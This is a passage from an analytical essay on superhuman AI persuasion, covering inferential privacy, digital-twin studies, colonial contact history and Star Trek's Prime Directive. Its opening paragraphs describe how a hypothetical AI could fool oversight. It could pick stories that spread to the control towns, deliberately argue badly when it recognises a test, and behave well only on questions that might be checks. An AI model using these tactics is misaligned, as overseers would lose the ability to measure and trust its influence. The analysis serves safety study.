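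The comparison of towns would be vulnerable too. The builder could choose stories that spread easily from town to town, so that people in the shielded towns came to believe them as well. If the stories became as widely believed there as in the exposed towns, the measured effect of contact would be zero. And when researchers asked the builder to argue for a planted falsehood, it might recognise the test and argue badly on purpose.

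Tests could still restrain a mind that couldn't tell when it was being tested. Suppose the builder gains 1 unit whenever it spreads a useful falsehood and loses 100 if the council catches it. If the council checks one claim in fifty at random, and its checks are reliable, the average penalty per falsehood is 2 units, which is more than the builder gains, so it does better by being honest. To make the checks harder to recognise, the council could ask questions that nobody can answer yet, such as how much traffic the bridge will carry next year, and score the builder's advice once the answer is known. The builder wouldn't need to be sincere, as long as it behaved well on every question that might be a check. But it could still sway people unchecked on matters where no answer would ever be available, for instance by getting them to find the old bridge ugly.

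Mitelut and colleagues argue that AI systems will increasingly have to judge these effects in place of humans. An evaluator as capable as the builder could probably predict that a certain message would push people towards buying a bridge. But it would see only the message the builder sent, not the thousands the builder had considered and rejected, so it might not be able to tell an argument chosen for its effect from one that is persuasive because it is right.

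## Is predicting a person in detail an intrusion on their mind?

A digital mind needs a model of a particular person to pick the one message in a thousand that will work on them. Building that model may wrong the person even if the mind never sends the message. Bostrom and Shulman give two examples of AIs that might violate privacy "merely by thinking". One works out what somebody looks like naked from ordinary photographs, which cruder software already attempts. The other builds an accurate model of someone's inner thoughts from behaviour that anyone can observe.

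Suppose a village priest has stopped believing in God and has told nobody. His parish has published his sermons for ten years. A digital mind reads them all, notices what he no longer mentions, and correctly concludes that he has lost his faith.

### Where the wrong might lie

It is hard to object to the mind collecting the sermons, since the priest preached them in public. Reading his diary would be different.

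It is less clear whether drawing the conclusion wrongs him. He kept quiet to control who knew, and the mind has taken that control away just as reading the diary would have. But his sister may have guessed the same thing from the same sermons, and most people would just call her perceptive. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) observes that such inferences are hard to count as violations under current ideas of privacy when the data were public or volunteered. Counting them also has an awkward consequence, which *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) describes. Once researchers find a link between visible traits and genes, anyone can use it to infer something about the genes of a person who never gave any data. By that standard, publishing the link would breach the privacy of everyone it applies to.

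A superhuman mind may also be unable to avoid drawing such conclusions, just as a literate person can't look at a road sign without reading it. A ban on inference would then forbid some of its ordinary thinking. It would be more reasonable to object to deliberate effort, such as combining the priest's sermons, library loans and holiday photographs to work out what he believes.

Storing the result adds the danger that it will be stolen or pass to a new owner with other plans. A stored model of the priest is also worse than a note recording that he has lost his faith, because whoever has the model could use it to answer questions nobody had thought of when the mind built it, such as what bribe he would accept.

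Using the model could mean offering him an overpriced retraining course in the week his doubts are worst. He could lose his job and his house if the model were disclosed to his bishop. Most of the tangible harm comes from use and disclosure, which outsiders are more likely to notice than a thought.

### How well software can model one person

No existing system comes close to the mind in this example. Researchers have been building "digital twins", language models meant to answer questions as a particular person would, mostly from information the person volunteered.

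The best-known attempt is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and a language model used each transcript to predict that person's answers to a long social survey. Its predictions were correct 69% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their answers only 81% of the time, so the researchers described the simulations as 85% as accurate as the participants themselves.

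This is less like mind-reading than it sounds. In a later revision, always guessing the most common answer to each question was right 59.3% of the time. People matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time, so by the same scoring method, this guess would be 75% as accurate as the people themselves. With both the interview and the person's answers to other survey questions, Claude Opus 5.5 was right 72.8% of the time, about two-thirds of the way from 59.3% to 79.5%.

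The interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. More information improved the predictions more than a better model did. With interviews alone, the newer model scored 69.4%, hardly better than its predecessor two years earlier, although the two scores don't seem to cover quite the same questions.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got more disappointing results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then gave the people and their twins 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. They scored how close each twin's answers were to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one-sixth of the scale and scores 0.833.

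| What the prediction used | Exact answers, Park and colleagues | Closeness, Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the individual | 59.3% | 0.734 |
| Demographic facts such as age and party | 60.4% | 0.746 |
| Detailed answers from the person | 72.8% | 0.748 |

Random answers scored 0.629 on the closeness measure, so a twin that scores near 0.75 may capture very little about its human. Five hundred answers added almost nothing beyond the demographic facts. The twins did somewhat better at predicting who would answer higher or lower than others, but the average correlation was only 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match. The two studies' results may differ partly because the social survey's questions were closer to what people had already discussed.

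Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, explain that digital twins can match a group's averages while failing to predict individuals. Shuffling the twins' answers at random among the participants would leave the averages unchanged, but we could no longer learn anything about a participant from the answers assigned to them. In their tests, twins could reproduce average effects while revealing little about which individuals differed from the average.

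Behaviour has also been harder to predict than opinion. Park's participants played games in which they divided real money, and none of the simulations built from their interviews or surveys predicted their choices better than the group average did. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested how well models predict personality from text that people had written, which is closer to the priest's case. Most models' predictions stayed near a general guess about the population, though GPT-4 was a partial exception.

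A single fact about a person can be easier to infer than a full picture of them. Mühlhoff (2023), in *Predictive privacy*, recalls that in 2011 an American supermarket chain identified pregnant customers from their purchases. But *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) questions the wider belief that AI can infer everything from everything. Many privacy laws give special protection to sensitive kinds of data, and that distinction would collapse if any data could reveal anything. A legislature that accepted this belief could give up on such laws too early.

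### Laws about brains and laws about predictions

Most law and advocacy about mental privacy began with devices that record the brain. In 2017 the ethicists Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed four new human rights: cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. Their right to mental privacy concerns information recorded from the brain, so it would cover data from a headset the priest wore but not what someone inferred from his sermons.

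Chile went furthest in turning such ideas into law. A 2021 amendment to its constitution requires special protection for brain activity and "the information derived from it". Two years later the Supreme Court considered a complaint against Emotiv, an American company whose consumer headset records the brain's electrical activity. The complaint came from Guido Girardi, a former senator who had helped initiate the amendment. According to Spichak's *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights*, the court unanimously ordered the company to erase his data.

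Stanford Law School's *Even Chile's Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* explains that the ruling dealt with stored recordings and did not settle how the law should treat scores or profiles that software later derives from them. In 2024 Chile's public health authority concluded that the headset was not a medical device and so fell outside its usual powers. A bill with more detailed rules was still before the Chamber of Deputies in April 2026. Some commentators think ordinary privacy law could have produced much of the result, but *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity* (Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino, 2024) argues that people need rights beyond the protection of personal data.

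None of this helps the priest. If a sermon counted as information derived from brain activity, as a lawyer could argue, so would everything else that anyone says or does.

In November 2025, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a broader text, a recommendation on neurotechnology. According to the UK National Commission for UNESCO (2026), it protects both neural data and information that could reveal mental states. Read broadly, such information includes sermons. But because the recommendation is about neurotechnology, it may not apply to a mind that uses no device. It is also not legally binding, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*.

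Mühlhoff starts from behaviour instead. He says that a prediction violates someone's "predictive privacy" if it concerns personal information, happens without their knowledge or against their will, and could lead to unequal treatment. This covers the priest. The prediction does not have to be correct, because wrong predictions can also lead to unequal treatment. Suppose 20 of a church's 1,000 priests have secretly lost their faith, and software flags 90% of them but also 10% of the believers. It will flag 18 unbelievers and 98 believers. If a bishop quietly stopped promoting everyone on the list, most of the priests he passed over would be believers.

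Mühlhoff also explains why individual consent gives little protection. If a few hundred former priests publish their sermons and say when they stopped believing, software can learn the pattern and apply it to every priest who said nothing. Even anonymous records would be enough. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, does not restrict the use of anonymous data, and a company may satisfy an erasure request by anonymizing the data and then keep using them to train predictive models. California's privacy law is clearer about inferences. It counts those about someone's psychological trends or attitudes as personal information when a company draws them to create a profile.

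For this reason Mühlhoff wants society to regulate the power to predict before anyone uses it. Society could tell a company not to build a predictive model, but a superhuman mind that understands people because it is generally intelligent could not give up that power so easily.

### Rules for models of people

The strictest rule would forbid all models of individuals. It would prevent most of the harms to the priest, but also stop a digital tutor from remembering which sums a pupil finds difficult. Almost any useful conversation involves some model of the other person.

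A milder rule would allow only coarse models, which predict groups. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a simulation, built without interviews or individual training records, that correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups about 84% of the time. Such a simulation could help a council plan a bus service. The rule would need a minimum group size, because a narrow enough group may contain only one person. Ten yes-or-no facts divide a town of 10,000 into 1,024 possible groups, with an average of about ten residents each. Fourteen facts give 16,384 possible groups, more than there are residents. Even large groups can be vulnerable, though. A seller could learn that widowers in general are loneliest on Sunday evenings without studying any one of them. Personalisation also added little to persuasion in the experiments with today's chatbots,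 so this rule might not hinder a manipulator much.

A rule limiting the purposes of inference would let a mind infer that a patient is depressed in order to offer treatment, but not to sell him a holiday. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) describes ways to check that a program does not base a decision on certain inferred facts, such as a pupil's private activities when a school predicts who needs help. This approach fits the view that the wrong lies mostly in how a prediction is used, but it does not address a priest's objection to being known. *You Still See Me* (2024) makes a similar objection, that a very useful prediction can itself be an intrusion, however well its makers protect the underlying data.

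People can block some inferences about themselves instead of trusting the mind not to use them. *Privacy Tradeoffs in Predictive Analytics* (Ioannidis, Montanari and colleagues, 2014) describes a way for users to give a recommendation service their ratings so that, within the paper's statistical model, no method of inference could guess a protected fact better than chance. In tests, it blocked inferences about gender, age and politics and reduced the recommendations' accuracy by less than 5%. Superior intelligence would not defeat such a guarantee, because the service never receives the information it would need. But a superhuman mind would usually have other sources, such as the priest's ten years of sermons, from which he could hardly remove every trace of his doubts.

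A duty to forget would require the mind to delete its model of a person after each conversation or at a set date. This would limit theft of the model and the build-up of detail over decades. It would offer little protection if the mind could rebuild the model from public material in a few seconds. Deleting records would also not remove what a system had learned from them in training, and in a talk announced by TU Wien (2023), Mühlhoff called trained models the biggest blind spot. Patients would also have to tell a digital doctor everything again if it forgot them.

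Finally, people could have a right to see the models made of them. If a superhuman mind is trying to persuade the farmer to sell her land, she could learn that it expects her to waver at any mention of her father, and then prepare for that or correct the model. But the full model might be too large for her to read, and a summary would come from the same mind that is trying to persuade her. The priest might learn from his model that he had lost his faith before he had admitted it to himself, and showing him this would be a drastic way to change his beliefs. A suspicious husband could also press his wife to show him her model.

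A sensible combination would allow coarse models of people for general planning, but models of individuals only for a service the person has asked for. Each individual model would have a deletion date and a ban on other uses. The priest never asked for a service, so a mind would break this rule by modeling him, even before it told the bishop anything.

### Predicting in order not to manipulate

An honest speaker may need to predict how someone will react in order to avoid manipulating them, so any limit on prediction creates a problem. If the farmer's adviser does not know how much she misses her father, it may mention him innocently and sway her through grief. Knowing this would let the adviser leave him out, but it would also let the adviser mention him when her grief would sway her most.

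In an invented example, a digital doctor has two truthful ways to describe an operation. The first frightens 10% of patients into refusing an operation they would want on calm reflection, and the second does the same to a different 10%. A doctor without a model of each patient's reactions will frighten 10% into refusing whichever description it uses. With perfect models, a well-meaning doctor could frighten nobody into refusing, while one that wanted to save the hospital money could frighten 20%. Both doctors would have the same models, so an inspector could not tell the doctors apart by examining them.

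The simplest way to avoid this is to ask. The doctor can ask whether a patient prefers figures or a description, and the adviser can ask the farmer whether she wants to talk about her father. Asking would take time, and they would learn less than they could from a model, but the listener would decide what to reveal. Another option is to give everyone the same approved wording, as medicine leaflets do. Some people would still react badly, but the speaker couldn't choose which ones.

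A third possibility is to let the mind use its model of the listener only to veto messages. It would write a message without consulting the model, then use the model to check whether the message was likely to distress or mislead the listener. The number of vetoes would have to be small, because a mind that could reject 999 drafts out of a thousand would in effect be choosing the message. Even one veto per message, with a fixed second draft as the replacement, gives the mind a choice between two texts each time, and over 20 messages that again makes about a million possible sequences. The rule would slow down a manipulator in a short exchange, but would do less in a friendship that lasted for years.

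### Could a model of a person be someone?

A sufficiently detailed model of the farmer might itself have experiences. Bostrom and Shulman warn of "mind crime", in which an AI creates conscious or otherwise morally significant beings inside its own mind and mistreats them. In their example, a digital actor's method acting produces an inner character that suffers although the actor does not.

If the farmer's persuader tested forty thousand ways of mentioning her father on such a model, the model might have felt real grief each time. Accurate prediction alone would not prove that it felt anything, since a table of the most common survey answers also predicts people fairly well and presumably feels nothing. Today's twins are language models given a transcript or a set of answers, and whether any language model has experiences is disputed. Nobody knows how detailed a model would have to be to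 have them. But if a model of the farmer did have interests, a duty to forget her could require the mind to delete it, and so to kill someone who remembered being her.

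## What does the history of contact between unequal societies show?

No society has yet lived alongside superhuman minds, but many have lived alongside much more powerful human societies. Their history covers whole lifetimes and cultures, which no experiment with chatbots does. However, persuasion usually arrived together with disease, armed force and the theft of land, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the outcome.

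### Schools built to replace a culture

Canada's residential schools are among the clearest cases of deliberate cultural domination. For well over a century, church and state took Indigenous children (First Nations, Inuit and Métis) from their families and brought them up in boarding schools. According to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada's *Honouring the truth, reconciling for the future* (2015), the purpose was to weaken the children's ties to their families and cultures and "to indoctrinate children into a new culture". The commission called this cultural genocide and described it as part of a wider policy that also sought to abolish Aboriginal governments and terminate the treaties.

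The commission heard more than 6,000 witnesses, most of them former pupils. Its figures include about 150,000 pupils, 37,951 claims for injuries from physical and sexual abuse, and 3,201 reported deaths (University of Alberta, *A few facts and findings from the Truth and Reconciliation Commission*, 2017). The commission's chair, Murray Sinclair, thought 6,000 deaths was closer to the truth. On those figures, between one pupil in 47 and one in 25 died. As The Tyee (2025) points out, the commission's report shows repeatedly that thousands of children died and that officials who knew how bad the schools were ignored the consequences. Some commentators have denied this, citing uncertainty about ground surveys of possible graves.

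The United States ran a similar system. Newland (2024), in *Federal Indian Boarding School Initiative Investigative Report, Volume II*, counts 417 federal schools in 37 states or territories and confirms at least 973 deaths. Another 1,025 institutions fell outside the report's definition of a federal school but had similar aims.

The schools took children who had not yet absorbed their parents' language and customs, so they didn't have to convince any adults. They did this in the same communities for generations. A girl who came home unable to talk to her grandmother could not pass on what her grandmother knew. Even after a century of coercion, First Nations in British Columbia still speak about 30 languages, though some have few fluent speakers left.

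*Suicide among First Nations people, Métis and Inuit (2011-2016)*, a Statistics Canada paper by Kumar and Tjepkema, reviews earlier research linking the schools to family breakdown, mental illness, and later suicidal thoughts and attempts among the children of former pupils. The same communities also lost land, suffered discrimination and had many children taken into foster care from the 1960s on, so nobody can assign an exact share of the harm to the schools.

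### Community control and youth suicide

The best-known attempt to measure what protects people after such treatment is Chandler and Lalonde's 1998 study, *Cultural Continuity as a Hedge Against Suicide in Canada's First Nations*. In earlier interviews, more than four in five of about 50 suicidal adolescents could give no reason for regarding themselves as the same person over time, while other young psychiatric patients always could. Chandler and Lalonde reasoned that a culture normally helps young people connect their past with their future, and that those whose culture had been broken up would be at greater risk of suicide.

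They looked at all 196 First Nations communities, or bands, in British Columbia between 1987 and 1992. The suicide rate among Native people aged 15 to 24 was 108 per 100,000 a year, compared with 24 for everyone of that age in the province. They checked each band for six signs that it was preserving or rebuilding its culture, which they chose largely because governments already kept records of them.

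| Sign | Youth suicides per 100,000 a year where present | Where absent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-government | 18.2 | 121.0 |
| Early pursuit of land claims | 86.8 | 147.3 |
| Control of health services | 89.0 | 125.1 |
| Control of police and fire services | 99.0 | 123.7 |
| Buildings for cultural use | 99.4 | 128.7 |

The sixth sign was that most children attended a school run by the band. It was also associated with fewer suicides, although the paper's figures for it are slightly inconsistent. Bands with none of the six signs had a youth suicide rate of 137.5, and bands with all six had no youth suicides.

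Some of these rates rest on very few deaths. Only 2,201 young people lived in self-governing bands, so a rate of 18.2 over five years means two deaths. At the other bands' rate there would have been about 13. Chance would seldom produce so large a gap if the deaths were independent, but suicides often come in clusters. Eight more deaths in a single self-governing band would have raised the rate for all such bands from 18 to 91.

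Chandler and Lalonde also stress that 111 of the bands had no youth suicides, and conclude that communities differ enormously. That figure is weak evidence, because there were only 97 deaths, about one for every two bands. If every band had been the same size and equally at risk, we would expect about 119 to have had none. The differences between tribal councils, which are larger alliances of bands, are harder to attribute to chance. Six of the 29 councils had no youth suicides, when we would expect only about one if all councils had been the same size and equally at risk. When Chandler and Lalonde repeated the study for 1993 to 2000, mostly the same communities had high or low rates, and bands with more of the signs again had fewer suicides.

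The pattern is probably real, but its cause is uncertain. A community that is already doing well may be better able to win a land claim and less likely to lose young people to suicide. Chandler and Lalonde acknowledge that some third factor may explain both. They tested poverty and found almost no link between a band's suicide rate and a combined measure of its income, housing, work and education. Kumar and Tjepkema, who compared individuals across Canada, found that income, employment, education, marital status and living on a reserve accounted for 78% of the extra suicide risk among First Nations adults. Both results can be true, because poverty might help explain why First Nations people are at greater risk than other Canadians without explaining why one poor band has a higher suicide rate than another.

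It is also unclear whether the signs measure culture. Band ownership of a fire engine, for example, has little to do with tradition. *Trends in Adolescent Suicide by Method in the US, 1999-2020* (2024) classes five of the six signs as advocacy and empowerment. It classes only the cultural buildings as cultural, and these were associated with one of the smallest differences in suicide rates. Oster, Grier and colleagues (2014) raise the same doubt in *Cultural continuity, traditional Indigenous language, and diabetes in Alberta First Nations*, but they also report a later finding by Chandler and Lalonde that is plainly about culture: youth suicide was six times lower in bands where more than half the members knew their indigenous language.

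Oster and his co-authors found a similar pattern for diabetes in 31 First Nations in Alberta. Communities with more knowledge of their Indigenous language had less diabetes, even after adjustment for social and economic conditions. The Cree and Blackfoot leaders they interviewed mostly refused to separate the two explanations. For them, self-government mattered little unless it grew out of their own culture. Elsewhere the evidence is patchier. *Health effects of Indigenous language use and revitalization* (2022) found that nearly four-fifths of reports on language and mental health or suicide were positive. But in *Protective Factors against Self-Harm and Suicidality among Australian Indigenous Adolescents* (2022), young people who valued their cultural identity, according to their parents, were at no lower risk than others. As of 2019, nobody had published a replication of the British Columbian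 suicide findings from another part of Canada.

If local control is what protects people, keeping a society's customs unchanged may matter less than letting its members run their own schools, clinics and courts. The islanders who gave up their old tunes might be fine as long as they still governed the island.

### What the missions left behind

Contact can also bring benefits that people's descendants would not want to give up. In 1609, Jesuits began founding missions among the Guaraní, a people of what are now Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay. The missions eventually numbered 30 and held more than 120,000 people at their peak. The Jesuits' aim was conversion, but they also taught boys and girls reading, writing and arithmetic, and trained adults in crafts such as masonry and embroidery. Portugal expelled the order from its empire in 1759, and Spain did the same in 1767.

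*The Mission* (Valencia Caicedo, 2019) found that people in former Jesuit mission areas still had 10% to 15% more schooling 250 years later. An earlier version put the difference at about 0.7 of a year and found incomes about 10% higher. The Jesuits may have picked places that would have prospered anyway, so Valencia Caicedo also looked at missions they had founded but abandoned before 1659, and found no lasting effect there. Franciscan missions, which put less weight on teaching, had no lasting effect either. The schooling, rather than the priests or the site, seems to have made the difference.

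Valencia Caicedo summarises similar findings by Nathan Nunn on Africa. In 2010 Nunn found that places with colonial missions were more religious than others long afterwards, and in 2014 that they had more education. But Valencia Caicedo also mentions missions in twentieth-century Guatemala that did not emphasise literacy. What people gained depended a good deal on what the missionaries chose to offer.

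Some economists doubt that such studies can separate a mission's effect from the effects of its location and the people who joined it. *When selection trumps persistence* examines this problem using an 1849 census of mission residents in South Africa's Cape Colony. It argues that most estimates assume, without enough checking, that missionaries did not settle on better land and that the people who joined them were no different from those who stayed away. The abandoned Jesuit sites address the concern about land better than the concern about people, since the Guaraní who stayed in a mission for decades may have differed from those who left.

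A more basic limit of the Guaraní study is that all the places it compares went through colonial rule. It measures one kind of contact against another, so it can't show how the Guaraní would have fared if Europeans had left them alone. Schooling and income also leave out what the Guaraní may have lost, such as their old religion and the freedom to move. But they had their own reasons for joining the missions, which gave them protection in a region where slave raiders were active.

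The Jesuits preached and printed books in Guaraní, which is now an official language of Paraguay that most of the population can speak. Valencia Caicedo found that families near the old missions passed on more traditional medicine and myths than families elsewhere. A people can evidently adopt much from a stronger society and keep its own language, although it is hard to prove that the Jesuits' policy saved Guaraní.

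### Choosing the teachers

Japan in the late nineteenth century took even more from abroad and had far more control over what it took. American warships arrived in 1853 to demand access to its ports, and by 1858 Japan had signed treaties that limited its tariffs and placed foreigners under the legal authority of their own consuls. Reformers seized power in 1868 in the name of the Meiji emperor and announced that they would seek knowledge throughout the world. Between 1871 and 1873, many of the government's leading members toured the United States and Europe to see what was worth copying.

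Japan chose its models from several Western countries. Its navy learned mainly from Britain, and its army learned from France and then from Germany, which had just defeated France. The constitution of 1889 drew heavily on German models. The government hired foreign engineers and teachers on fixed contracts and sent students abroad so that Japanese staff could replace the foreigners. By 1899 it had ended foreigners' legal privileges in Japan, and in 1905 Japan defeated Russia in a war.

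Japan chose what to adopt, but it did so under threat. A small elite made the choices, and ordinary people who objected to conscription and compulsory schooling in the 1870s sometimes rioted. The experience also did not make the government gentler with weaker peoples. In the north, it settled the land of the Ainu, pushed them into farming and taught their children in Japanese.

Japan's leaders could choose among foreign advisers partly because the stronger societies competed with each other. If British advice seemed self-serving, they could ask a German. People could do something similar with superhuman minds that had different makers and interests, but not if the minds were copies of one program or had secretly agreed on what to say. Japan's fixed-term contracts would be harder to imitate, because they relied on a Japanese engineer being able to learn everything his Scottish instructor knew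 and then replace him, and no amount of study would let a biological human replace a superhuman mind.

### Peoples who stay apart

The opposite policy is to have no contact. For most of the twentieth century, Brazilian officials sought out isolated peoples in the Amazon, often by leaving machetes and cooking pots for them to find. This was often disastrous, because isolated people have little immunity to common infections. The Panará numbered several hundred when officials made contact in 1973, and about 80 were left two years later. In 1987 Brazil's agency for indigenous affairs reversed the policy. Since then it has tried to protect the land of isolated peoples and keep others out, making contact only when a group faces urgent danger. Peru passed a law in 2006 that creates reserves for such peoples, but it lets the state authorise resource extraction there in some circumstances.

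Robert Walker, Lisa Sattenspiel and Kim Hill compiled records of 117 epidemics among 59 indigenous societies in and around the Amazon between 1875 and 2008. The epidemics killed more than 11,000 people, mostly through measles, influenza and malaria. Death rates fell over the period and as time passed after a group's first peaceful contact.

In a June 2015 *Science* editorial, *Protecting isolated tribes*, the anthropologists Walker and Hill argued that governments should plan contact carefully rather than wait for it to happen. They thought small isolated populations were unlikely to survive in the long run, because loggers, miners and drug traffickers would reach them anyway and would bring no doctors. They said a well-prepared team with interpreters and medical staff could prevent most of the deaths if it stayed long enough to treat the first infections. They also disputed that these peoples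 had freely chosen isolation. Some who later came out of isolation said that fear of being killed or enslaved had kept them in the forest, and that they had wanted tools and outside contact.

Survival International, which campaigns for tribal peoples, replied that isolated groups do well where governments keep invaders off their land. It said Walker and Hill's proposal would help those who wanted the land opened up, and that contact should happen only if the people themselves seek it. AIDESEP, the main federation of indigenous organisations in the Peruvian Amazon, has also pressed for reserves for decades.

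Some of the facts support each side. In 2014 members of an isolated group came out of the forest in the Brazilian state of Acre and caught influenza, and a government medical team treated them successfully. But a government that cannot keep loggers out of a reserve may also be unable to keep a medical team there for a year. Land protection has also remained weak. In September 2025 a Peruvian government commission voted against creating Yavarí Mirim, a reserve of more than a million hectares that indigenous organisations had sought for over twenty years. The following month Survival International counted at least 196 isolated groups worldwide and warned that half could be gone within ten years if governments and companies did not act.

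The argument about what these people want is harder to settle than the medical one, because asking an isolated people whether they want contact requires making contact. Outsiders have also already influenced their present way of life, since many descend from people who fled deeper into the forest during the rubber boom of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. A human community that withdrew from digital minds would at least know something of what it was refusing, though its members' grandchildren might not.

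### How influence took hold

Across these cases, the stronger side changed the weaker in several ways that had little to do with argument. The most powerful was control of children's schooling, which worked through force in Canada and through a mixture of attraction and need in the Guaraní missions. Its effects lasted for generations in both. It would also be the easiest to repeat by accident. If a digital tutor teaches better than any human, parents will want it for good reasons, and within thirty years most adults may have spent more of their childhood talking to that tutor than to anyone in their family. The British Columbian findings make it reasonable, though no more than that, for a community to insist on the power to choose and dismiss its children's teachers.

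The machetes created material dependence. People who have used steel for a few years forget how to make stone axes, or no longer want to, and must then stay on good terms with whoever supplies the steel. The leaders in Alberta similarly described their nations' dependence on the federal government as a trap that was hard to escape. Dependence on a digital doctor could have the same effect, because patients would find it hard to quarrel with a mind that was keeping them alive, even over something unrelated to medicine.

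Prestige can change a society's customs without any supplier. Although no treaty required it, Japanese ministers gave Western-style balls in Tokyo in the 1880s, partly to persuade European diplomats that Japan was civilised. The islanders who come to prefer the digital composers' music are in much the same position.

Stronger societies also recruited elites. Valencia Caicedo notes that the Jesuits educated the ruling families of the colonial capitals while founding missions in the backlands. Winning over a few influential people takes much less effort than persuading everyone. A digital mind that wanted a town of 10,000 to approve its bridge might only need to spend time with a dozen councillors and the newspaper editor, and a study of average opinion in the town could miss this influence until the vote.

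Finally, losing land took away the means of living differently. Some of this land was lost through lawful transactions. In 1887 the United States began dividing the common land of many tribes into private plots. It sold much of the remaining land to settlers, and many of the tribal members who received plots later sold or lost them. By 1934 tribal land had shrunk from about 138 million acres to about 48 million. Each sale might have looked reasonable to the seller, but together the sales could leave a tribe with too little land to go on living as a people. The same could happen if a superhuman mind talks the farmer into selling and makes equally good offers to the farmer's neighbours.

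### Where the analogy breaks down

Much of what colonisers did to indigenous cultures was meant to gain them land, labour and converts. A law-abiding digital mind might want none of these, so the history of residential schools is a poor guide to what such minds would choose to do. This difference in motives is less reassuring about minds that work for human owners, who may want a farmer's land as much as settlers did.

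Disease matters even more to the comparison, because it caused much of the death in the Americas and also changed beliefs. When most of the elders in a village die within a month, their knowledge dies with them, and the survivors may wonder whether the newcomers' god is stronger. Epidemics therefore caused some of the cultural collapse that followed contact with Europeans. Digital minds would not carry diseases like measles, so anyone who attributes all of that collapse to meeting a more capable society will overestimate the danger.

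In other respects, the past may make the danger look too small. Europeans had better weapons and ships than the people they colonised, but they were no cleverer. They misunderstood the people they ruled, argued among themselves and needed generations to change a culture. Canadian officials took children by force partly because they could not persuade the parents to give up their way of life. A mind that could persuade them would not need force, and its success would look much more like free choice. It could also work faster. The Jesuits had 158 years with the Guaraní, which is long enough for people to adapt new customs to old ones.

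The capability gap also affects whether the weaker society can recover. First Nations have fought land claims in Canadian courts with lawyers as able as the government's, and Japan caught up with the countries it learned from in less than forty years. A human community could not expect to catch up with a superhuman mind in the same way, so it would have to keep from the start whatever control it would need later.

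The lessons that still apply despite these differences are mostly about institutions. Contact did the least damage, and sometimes a lot of good, where the weaker society kept its own government, could choose among several outsiders, and went on using its own language. Good intentions were little protection. Many people who ran residential schools believed they were helping the children, and Wei Dai warned that an AI system sincerely trying to help could make the same mistake. The Amazonian reserves show that a policy of separation needs a boundary and somebody willing to defend it. Such a boundary is easier to draw around a forest than against a digital mind, whose messages could reach people through any phone or be passed on by a relative.

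The history of contact gives the least support to the assumption that law will restrain the stronger side. Canada had courts, elections and treaties when it ran the residential schools. But most First Nations people could not vote in federal elections until 1960 without giving up their legal status, and from 1927 to 1951 it was an offence to raise money for a land claim without the government's permission.

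## What do the Prime Directive and other fictional rules of non-interference show?

The best-known policy of leaving a weaker society alone is the fictional Prime Directive in *Star Trek*, which bars the crews of Starfleet, a future federation's exploration and defence service, from interfering with the natural development of other civilisations. Özkural borrowed the name for his proposed rule for AIs. For almost sixty years the programme's writers have been inventing situations in which obeying the directive looks wrong, and these make good thought experiments.

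Viewers first heard of the Prime Directive on 9 February 1967. In *Star Trek versus Imperialist Doctrine*, Varoufakis (2021) notes that this was hours after American aircraft had bombed Haiphong harbour in Vietnam. He regards the directive as a home-grown American doctrine against imperialism. For decades characters only paraphrased it. According to the *Star Trek* fan site Redshirts Always Die (2022), the full text first appeared on screen in January 2022, in an episode of the animated series *Prodigy*, whose writers took it from a book by David A. Goodman.

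Memory Alpha, a fan encyclopedia, reproduces two sections of the Prime Directive. Section 1 protects civilisations below a set level of technological or social development. Crews may not identify themselves or their mission, mention space or other worlds, or interfere with the planet's social, cultural or technological development. Section 2 covers societies that have reached that level or already know about space or other worlds. Crews must study a society's laws and customs before engaging with it, and obey its restrictions if they have diplomatic relations with it. They also may not interfere with its social development, but Section 2 doesn't mention cultural or technological development.

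### A people ruled by a computer

In the 1967 episode "The Return of the Archons", Captain Kirk finds a planet whose people placidly obey Landru, a computer that has kept order for 6,000 years. When his first officer, Spock, reminds him of the Prime Directive, Kirk replies that it "refers to a living, growing culture" and asks whether Spock thinks this is one. He then argues the computer into destroying itself.

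Kirk assumes that the directive protects a society's ability to direct its own future, and that there is nothing to protect once a ruler has removed that ability. This is a good argument. Landru's planet is a case of lock-in, and defending the islanders' right to change their minds doesn't require defending a machine that prevents people from changing theirs.

The trouble is that the captain apparently decides when the directive applies, as Ready Steady Cut's *Star Trek* recap (2018) observes, and this captain's ship is under attack from Landru at the time. Colonial powers often called the societies they took over stagnant. The literary scholar M. Keith Booker notes that Kirk leaves a team behind to make the culture more "human", which in practice means more like Kirk's own. A local resistance movement helps Kirk, and its existence is better evidence that people want to be free of Landru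 than Kirk's own impression of them.

In a later series, set more than a century afterwards, another crew finds Landru running again. The captain complains that somebody should have monitored the planet, and her first officer replies that the directive forbade it. When Starfleet removed the planet's government, it took on a duty that its own rule prevented it from carrying out.

### Letting a people die

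In "Pen Pals" (1989), the android officer Data answers a radio call from a child, Sarjenka, whose planet is breaking up. He talks to her for eight weeks before asking his captain, Jean-Luc Picard, for help. Memory Alpha's *Pen Pals (episode)* quotes the officers' debate. Worf calls the directive "an absolute", and the ship's doctor finds such rigidity callous and a little cowardly. Riker suggests that the planet's destruction may be part of a cosmic plan. A colleague answers that the ship's arrival may be part of it too. This defeats Riker's argument, because any decision would fit such a plan.

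Picard makes a better argument when he asks whether a crew that would stop an earthquake would also stop an epidemic, a war, or a government that enslaves millions. Each step looks small, but by the end they would be running the planet. He adds that the directive keeps emotion from overwhelming the crew's judgement.

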